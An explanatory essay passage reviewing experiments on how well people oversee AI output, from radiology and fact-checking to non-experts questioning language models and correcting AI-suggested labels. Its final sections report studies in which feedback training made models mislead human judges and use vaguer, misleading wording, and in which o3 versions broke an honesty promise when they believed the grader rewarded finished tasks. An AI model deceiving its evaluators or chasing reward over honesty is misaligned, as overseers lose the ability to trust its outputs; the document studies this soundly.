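There is little proof so far that training or experience would help radiologists combine the evidence better. About 60% of the participants had already worked with AI tools, and all of them studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions before they started, but only 48% improved on average with the AI. Martin found that radiologists who were less accurate without the AI gained more from it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching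 people to judge their own accuracy would increase the benefit.

Evidence from everyday practice is hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year, and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. To tell which, we would need to know whether the reports they still rejected were more often the AI's mistakes.

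Alternatively, radiologists could record their own probability first, and a formula could combine it with the AI's. This would use their evidence without asking them to judge how much it overlaps with the AI's. The researchers leave this option for later work because radiologists who knew about the formula might exaggerate their answers to influence the result.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, has since argued for separate roles for AI and humans in practice, in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes the editorial. In that article, Rajpurkar adds that the discussion would change completely once AI systems could handle the range of tasks that a senior medical resident does.

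### Testing a division of work with fact-checkers

In the radiology study, the researchers calculated how well dividing the cases would work but didn't try it. Two of them later tested the idea on a simpler task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated January 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked members of the American public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web, but the AI, a 2024 language model called GPT-4o, had no internet access.

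First, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, always seeing the AI's probability that the statement was true. When the AI gave 50%, making its answer no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

The researchers used these results to predict how well different arrangements would work, and then tried five of them on about 2,000 new participants.

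| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels (likely false, uncertain, likely true) | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

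All five results were within two percentage points of the predictions. The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time. People improved on this only in the arrangements where they left the confident answers to the AI. In those arrangements, seeing the AI's probability for the remaining statements made almost no difference to accuracy. A formula using both the AI's probabilities and people's answers would have reached 75.3%, hardly better than the best arrangement.

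Unlike the radiologists, the fact-checkers became more accurate when they saw the AI's probability, by 3.4 points when they had to judge every statement. This is probably because they had separate evidence. The AI relied on what it had learned in training, while people could look a statement up. Their information was close to conditionally independent of the AI's, so they had little to count twice. It wasn't fully independent, since people also found the statements that the AI was confident about slightly easier.

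The fact-checkers' main mistake was overconfidence. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the fact-checkers' distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They suggest that professionals such as radiologists may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. We can't tell from two experiments whether this is right, because the tasks were so different.

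Dividing the work also means that nobody reviews the AI's confident answers, which is safe only if that confidence is justified. To make sure it was, the fact-checking researchers adjusted GPT-4o's probabilities before the experiment, using thousands of statements with known answers. A hospital would need patients with known diagnoses to do the same, but for most chest findings the best available answer still comes from a panel of radiologists.

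## Physicians and teachers who were given wrong AI answers

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's can't have copied it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think a case through before they see a suggestion. In the usual version, the reviewer then sees the AI's answer and may change their own. The hospital or school acts on this final answer, which the AI may have influenced.

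Researchers test whether the final judgment is still independent by showing people AI answers that the researchers know are wrong. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment saw these answers from the start. In several other experiments, some or all of the participants judged the case before seeing the AI's answer.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, all German-speaking. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with pictures of the sound on the screen. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests, but they had edited its answers by hand. The answers were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the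 next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before each recording. The other half listened first, gave their own answer and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's answer and could replay the recording before giving a final answer.

Final accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block but better than the AI once it began to fail, so they must have caught some of its errors. But they would have done better still without the AI. In the group that judged first, unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, and in the last three blocks it was higher than the accuracy of the participants' final answers.

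Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two options, so every mistake was an agreement with the AI, and the two groups missed the AI's errors 48% and 35% of the time, respectively.

Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks, and chance would not easily explain that difference, but the gap in the last block is less certain. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, its standard error is about 7 points, so a gap of 12.5 points could be due to chance. The experiment provides no evidence that judging first protected the final answer, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

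The participants who judged first could still hear the difference between a normal heart and an abnormal one. Their first answers contained that information throughout, but their revised answers lost part of it. Anyone who saw only the final answers might have concluded that the participants had become worse at listening.

Suppose, for illustration, that participants are right 75% of the time on their own and that their mistakes are independent of the AI's. Their first answers would then differ from the AI's on 30% of recordings in the first block, 45% in the second, 50% in the third and 75% in the last. A hospital that compared the two sets of answers would soon have seen that something had changed. But only 12.5% of the participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes directly.

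It was reasonable to defer to the AI on any single recording. Someone who is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should expect the AI to be right in eight out of nine disagreements. The warning sign was the number of disagreements, which is hard to track while listening to heartbeats. Participants seem to have blamed themselves instead. Schlicker and colleagues report that participants' confidence in their first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence probably didn't drop much further than their trust, since confidence in the final answers and trust in the AI both ended about a third of a point lower on five-point scales.

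The last block is the hardest to interpret because the researchers paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning. They can't tell whether participants were reacting to the AI's errors, the mismatch or both. The final answers were also less accurate than the unaided ones in the second and third blocks, which had no mismatch. The whole experiment is also limited because the AI always got worse and never recovered, only 24 people provided unaided answers, and nobody examined an actual patient.

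### Which answer comes first

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar loss among members of the public. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which contradicted the testimony in the third case.

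One group gave a judgment, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed that rating. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, then gave a judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The table shows how many people were right about the third case.

| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, without the AI's rating on screen | 66% | 37% |
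| Answer when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

Whether people judged before or after seeing the wrong rating made a large difference to their own judgments (top row). But the group that judged first became 23 points less accurate after seeing the rating, and the remaining difference between the groups (bottom row) could easily be due to chance.

Of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended up with the AI's wrong answer, 32 with the right one, and 32 with "medium." Many had apparently compromised between the testimony and the AI's rating. Their miss rate was only 14%, but half of those who rejected the AI's answer didn't end up with the right one.

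A second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer testimony. The AI was wrong about three of the cases. Participants now rated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence, those who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for those who had. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who had not seen the rating and 71 for those who had. After both groups had responded to the AI's ratings, 31% of those who judged before seeing them were right about all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

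Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can improve people's final answers, and did in some earlier experiments, but it doesn't do so reliably. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's did better and followed the AI less often. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, people who predicted how defendants would behave before trial were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's.

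In a Columbia University study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians each viewed 12 photographs of skin conditions and gave up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. To test the effect of order, the researchers showed them the diagnosis of an AI, which was right about 79% of the time, either before or after their first attempt. Some physicians saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. Physicians who saw the AI's output first then reconsidered each case with it hidden, so everyone made two attempts.

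The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy, either for the physicians or for 623 members of the public who did a simpler task. But Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, whose correct answers all came from cases the AI had got right. Showing the AI first increased the proportion of deferential physicians in most conditions, and by 19 percentage points among those who saw a language model's explanation. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, Xu calls this a form of automation bias visible even in physicians.

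That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, and the AI was wrong about two or three of each physician's cases. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still get all of those cases wrong about three times out of four, and would often count as deferential. The comparison between the two orders is fairer than the label because physicians were randomly assigned. But the 153 physicians were split among eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 percentage points is roughly four people. The abstract of the final version in *Nature Medicine* is suitably cautious, stating that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias."

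The study also found that wrong AI diagnoses hardly affected physicians' accuracy, but this is less reassuring because their accuracy started at only 11.5% and had little room to fall.

### Doctors who gave up a right answer

An experiment with skin specialists is a better test because they started from a much higher level. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from a language model that had searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cited the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own.

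Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues report counts that let us separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| Physicians' answers | Correct when the AI was right (644 decisions) | Correct when the AI was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, alone | 73% | 52% |
| Final answer, after seeing the AI's | 90% | 34% |

The physicians' accuracy rose overall because the AI was right seven times out of eight. Their final accuracy was still below the AI's own 87.5%, so they would have scored higher by copying it. However, seeing the AI's answers made the physicians less useful as a check on it. They knew the right answer to about half of the questions the AI got wrong, but after seeing its answers they answered only a third of those questions correctly.

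The top row also shows a dependence that judging first can't remove. Before the physicians saw anything from the AI, they were already 21 points less accurate on the questions it got wrong than on the ones it got right. The questions it got wrong were probably harder for both, so this is a case of shared blind spots. After the physicians saw its output, the difference grew to 56 points.

In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

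Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look verified even if the passage doesn't establish that answer. That seems plausible, and it would be a serious weakness in systems that cite sources so that people can check them. A physician who reads only the passages the AI selected doesn't see the evidence it left out. But the researchers didn't vary the citations at random. Physicians who were unsure to begin with may have been both more easily satisfied by a citation and readier to switch, so the citation may not have caused the change. The crucial group also had only 23 decisions, so the true share who keep their answer could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%.

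No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the changes may have come from a second look at the question. A second look is unlikely to explain why physicians improved on the questions the AI got right and got worse on the others.

Physicians might learn to disregard an AI's wrong labels if they could see whether their patients recovered. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians and a fictitious drug for a fictitious disease. An AI had labeled half of 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

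The physicians treated 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own treatment choices had made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "sensitive" patients would recover and 48% of the others, because more of the "sensitive" patients got the drug. A physician who watched the overall recovery rates would think the AI had been right. To discover the error, physicians had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and the experiment gave them enough cases of both kinds to do so. Vinas and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the drug had no effect. Physicians again trusted the labels and also failed to realize that the drug didn't work.

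### Would a colleague's error do the same?

Physicians can also be misled when they are free to ignore the AI and have had training in its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

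One group received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians scored the participants' possible diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps without knowing who was in which group. The average score was 85% with sound recommendations and 73% with the flawed set, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases with sound recommendations and 76% with the flawed set.

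These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the score on the other three must have dropped by about 28 points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. The trial can't rule that out, because nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. As in the Dratsch experiment, every group also received recommendations, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of correct advice.

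The objection matters less to someone deciding how far to trust an approval, because a physician's acceptance of a wrong diagnosis is equally misleading whether the diagnosis came from a model or a colleague. It matters more to a hospital choosing a remedy. If people are bad at resisting any confident wrong suggestion, warnings specific to AI will leave much of the problem unaddressed, and replacing the AI with a colleague won't solve it.

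*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates the effect of an error's source by keeping the error the same and changing only who supposedly made it. The researchers showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, along with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or to an AI. They also varied the student's work so that the grade was either too harsh (four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8) or too lenient (only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2).

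The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair grade without relying on anyone else. If they had all left the grade of 5 unchanged, their grades would have been 3 points away from the fair grade.

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labeled as the AI's. After adjusting for differences such as subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for the AI. The lenient results were much less precise, so this difference, or even a somewhat larger one in either direction, could be due to chance. An analysis of both versions together still found that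 the label's effect depended on whether the suggested grade was too harsh or too lenient.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are therefore at least partly right. Teachers fell well short of fully correcting the wrong grade even when it came from a colleague. The AI label increased that shortfall modestly in one version and had no detectable effect in the other. It is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to the suggested grade, because no group graded the work without one. Some teachers may give credit for effort or dislike giving very low marks.

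The difference in grades is much better established than the explanation for it. Goulas and colleagues think that teachers left the harsh grade closer to 5 because strictness made the AI seem competent. In their analysis, ratings of the grader's ability account for 73% of the label's effect. But on average, teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both the harsh and lenient versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it was better. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

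People sometimes correct an AI more than they correct a colleague, as the radiologists did in the experiment by Sossavi et al. But in that experiment the AI and the colleague made different mistakes, whereas the teachers saw the same mistake under both labels.

Familiarity with technology doesn't seem to have helped the teachers catch the AI's errors. The AI label had a clear effect on the harsh grades of those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, and no clear effect on the others. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that confident users are worse at catching an AI's errors, but it also provides no evidence that they are better.

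## Non-experts who check a language model's answers

The physicians and teachers in these experiments judged work in their own fields. People also ask language models about subjects they know little about, and as models improve, even specialists may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have proposed many methods for it, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

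A reviewer who knows less than the model will approve most of its errors if they defer to it whenever they are unsure, but will reject many of its correct answers if they trust their own judgment.

### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time." Both used OpenAI models from 2023, which are far weaker than current ones, so the results are better evidence of how people check answers than of how well today's models perform.

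*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in many earlier experiments, the researchers assigned the model the wrong answer half of the time. A person who always agreed with such a model would be right only half of the time. Recchia and colleagues set a harder test, because a person who always agreed with their model would be right 75% of the time.

The first experiment had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered on their own, then questioned the model and answered again. They could not use any other source, and typically spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had already asked the model the questions directly, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

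Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model helped them a great deal, but they would have done better still by copying it. Recchia and colleagues also report that people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's was wrong. Combining that count with the overall accuracy gives roughly this breakdown:

| Participant's final answer | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) |
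|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 473 | 120 |
| Different from the model's | 103 | 72 |

People agreed with 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. This made it weak evidence that an answer was right: answers they agreed with were right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. They scored below the model because they overruled 103 of its right answers and only 72 of its wrong ones.

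The non-experts' confidence also only partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. During the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose on average 4.5-fold when the answer was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong (increases of 1.51 and 0.80 in log-odds).

Some of the 72 catches had little to do with checking. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person may have just agreed with it. Another 12 had causes such as mistakes in entering an answer, or involved people who learned nothing useful from the model. In the other 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or both. By that count, questioning the model exposed about a fifth of its errors.

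Checking for contradictions may not keep working. Recchia and colleagues point out that it won't work on a model whose false claims are consistent with one another, or on one that is good at deceiving people.

A random half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This made them more cautious. The odds they gave to the model's preferred answer rose 2.9-fold, compared with 5-fold among people who had not read the arguments. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on those it got right. Overall, 73% of their answers were right, compared with 69% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

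A persuasive argument for an answer is weak evidence if the model could have argued just as persuasively for the opposite answer. People can check this by reading both arguments. Doing so helped them when the model's answer was wrong, but that result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and each person faced only one wrong answer. Overall, the arguments made people's probability estimates less accurate, probably because they lowered people's confidence in a model that was usually right.

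### Twenty minutes of research

People who can consult only the model have no independent source of facts. In the second experiment, 106 British freelancers could use the whole web except AI tools. They answered 48 questions over several weeks, in much the same subjects as before. For each question, they gave a probability for every possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question for about 20 minutes and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

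Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, as those who had it were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to put a non-expert on the right track. A list written by the model under review may also leave out the points its answer got wrong.

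The research itself roughly doubled the odds people gave to the correct answer, but they also became more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. People without the list raised the odds they gave to the model's answer about 7-fold if it was right and 3.5-fold if it was wrong, according to a rough calculation from Recchia and colleagues' estimates. These figures cover the whole change from before people saw the model's answer to the end of their research. Someone who began undecided would have ended up 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one. The last 39 participants also became more confident in the model's wrong answers, even though they could earn $15 for every correct answer.

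Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both sentences began with the same four words, and GPT-4 suggested checking that those words meant "At the funeral, I." A person who looked them up and confirmed this would have verified part of the model's reasoning but learned nothing about which sentence was better.

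Confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that fits what one already believes, is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Some questions may have been so misleading that people who had never seen the model's answer would have found the same sources and drawn the same wrong conclusion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how confidence changed among people who researched the same questions without the model's answer.

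Ten people researched the questions without any AI, and they were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. If their mistakes were independent of the model's, an answer that one of them and the model both gave would be right 89% of the time. Their scores varied about three times as much as those of people who saw the model's answer without the list. Two of the ten got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 freelancers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this may be luck, but it is what one would expect if seeing the model's answer moves both good and bad researchers' scores toward the model's.

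### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2022. In their experiments, people who talked to a model did better than people alone or the model alone, both on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about a long text. The participants thought that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

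Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suspect a simpler reason for the success on the exam questions, which is that people may have answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If cross-examination had been the main source of the gain, one might expect longer conversations to have gone better, but people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

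That explanation is plausible but unproven, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also doesn't fit the questions about a long text, where the length of the conversation made no difference.

If people did answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest, their gain over the model alone would equal the share of questions that they know and the model gets wrong. For example, if a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model answers 70% correctly whether or not the person knows the answer, the person would get 20% + (80% × 70%) = 76% right. That is 6 points better than the model, and it requires no skill at judging the model's arguments. If the model improved to 95%, the gain would shrink to 1 point.

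As the model improves, how strongly an approval supports an answer depends on which facts the model learns. In this example, the reviewer catches the fifth of the model's errors that fall within their own knowledge, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. The ratio stays the same if the model improves evenly across all questions. But if the model first learns what many people know, its remaining errors will lie outside the reviewer's knowledge, and the ratio will fall to 1.

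*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes tests of four other oversight methods, each set up as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. In all four, the overseer's success rate fell as the system became stronger relative to the overseer.

One response is to ask people only about what they know. The best human experts each know one narrow field, but a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial answers. For each question, they pick one of the possible answers at random and ask a specialist in that answer's field whether it is correct. The specialist doesn't need to see the model's answer, so the model's answer can't influence the reply.

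On a question with four options, a wrong answer from the model will, a third of the time, match the option a specialist ruled out. If 10% of the model's answers match, about 30% of all its answers are wrong. At that level of accuracy, an estimate needs nearly four times as many partial answers as complete ones to be equally precise. The method also assumes that specialists are never wrong about their own fields. It measures the model's overall accuracy, so a user checking one particular answer learns something only if the specialist rules out that answer or confirms another.

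### Correcting suggested labels

Both a reviewer's knowledge and their willingness to object matter. Organizations that need labeled data, for instance to train an AI, often have a model suggest the labels and pay people to correct them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this work in an experiment with 2,784 Americans recruited online.

The participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table, the researchers showed a figure that they had chosen themselves but presented as extracted by an AI, and the participants judged whether it was correct. After three opening tables, each person judged seven more, four of which had wrong figures.

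Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The others only had to mark it as incorrect. People who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. They handled 68% of the tables correctly, compared with 66% in the other group, and an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics found no difference in accuracy. A manager who tracked only accuracy would therefore not notice that the extra work let more of the AI's errors through.

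Beck and colleagues think that people avoided the effort of making a correction, which probably explains the missed errors. False alarms may have dropped for a better reason, because someone who has to find the right figure may discover that the AI's figure was correct. The researchers recommend that one group flag the errors and another correct them, so that the effort of correcting doesn't influence the judgment.

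Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI that seemed unrelated to the task. People with more negative attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making reviewers more skeptical would help. But it suggests that a company whose reviewers are all enthusiastic about AI may overlook more of the AI's mistakes.

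A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did whether the figures in the opening tables were all right or all wrong. The type of error made a large difference. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, although a summary of the rules was on the screen. In one table, the figure was correct for a technical reason, and only 21% of people accepted it. More effort is unlikely to help a reviewer who doesn't understand the rule the AI has broken.

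The experiment can't show how much the suggestions themselves misled people, because nobody did the task without them.

### Grading a model on labels it suggested

Organizations may use corrected labels as the standard for judging how accurate a model is. If the same model suggested the labels, every error that the reviewers missed counts as a correct answer, so the model appears more accurate when reviewers miss more errors. For example, a model might label 80 of 100 documents correctly, and reviewers might keep those 80 labels and fix half of the other 20. The corrected labels would then match the model's on 90 documents, and the model would appear to be 90% accurate. If the reviewers fixed nothing, it would appear to be 100% accurate.

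*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 people who labeled the themes in quotations from community discussions. Five people read each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw a language model's suggestions and others didn't. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and moved their labels toward the model's. When the researchers graded the model against the labels it had influenced, its score rose significantly.

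These labels were matters of interpretation, so the people who followed the model weren't necessarily wrong. Some may have noticed a theme they would otherwise have missed. But the higher score isn't independent evidence that the model is good at the task, because its suggestions influenced the answers it was graded on. Using five readers instead of one doesn't solve this if all five saw the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues warn that researchers may overestimate quality if they treat agreement between such readers as a sign of it.

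Training a new model on the corrected labels causes a further problem because the model learns to repeat the mistakes that remain, such as the 10 wrong labels in the example with 100 documents. The people who review the new model have already let these mistakes through once. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a similar loop in which people correct a program's grades of other models' outputs and developers use the corrections to improve the program.

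The obvious remedy is for people to label some cases before they see the model's answers, and for developers to keep those cases for grading. The same article says this removes the model's influence but is slow and tedious. People without any support overlook things, interpret the instructions differently and change their standards as they go. Their labels will contain errors, but these are less likely to match the model's, so they don't automatically inflate its score.

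### What training on approval leaves behind

A model can also learn from its reviewers' approval directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and a second program learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the model to produce outputs that this program scores highly, which discourages only the mistakes that people notice.

The catch rates from Beck and colleagues' experiment can illustrate the result. Suppose a model makes 400 errors of the kinds they studied, and training removes exactly the ones reviewers catch.

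| Kind of error | Share that reviewers catch | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 100 | 18 |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | 77% | 200 | 46 |
| Misunderstood rule | 31% | 100 | 69 |
| Total | | 400 | 133 |

Before the model is trained, the reviewers miss 133 of its 400 errors, or 33%. After training, 133 errors remain, and the reviewers miss about 61 of them, or 46%, although they are as good as before at spotting each kind of error. Fewer errors get past them, but more than half of the model's errors are now of the kind that people find hardest to spot, so an approval is weaker evidence that an output is correct. This is dependence through selection, as when a face search puts forward an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

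In this example, training only removes errors. It could also make the remaining errors more convincing, since a model can earn a high rating by sounding right even when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this, in which researchers trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

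| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward based on passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even if people had approved every correct answer in the first row, the likelihood ratio of an approval would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.5. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but the programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test people wrote.

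Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In one, the training program cut most of the texts so short that the model often couldn't have worked out the right answer, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn a reward. When they fixed these problems in one of the three setups, the model's answers became more accurate as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the models in the other two setups. Wen's team replied that developers often have to shorten texts, and that real reviewers don't have time to read everything either. The experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has access to the facts, but it is poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads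 people.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the general concern. It compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. The model also used vague wording, empty rhetoric, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements more often. On political questions, most of these increases were small, between 4 and 10 percentage points.

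More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to pursue a good grade as a goal in itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, one set for each copy, that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. If a model pursues only what its developers want, this difference should hardly affect its behavior. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

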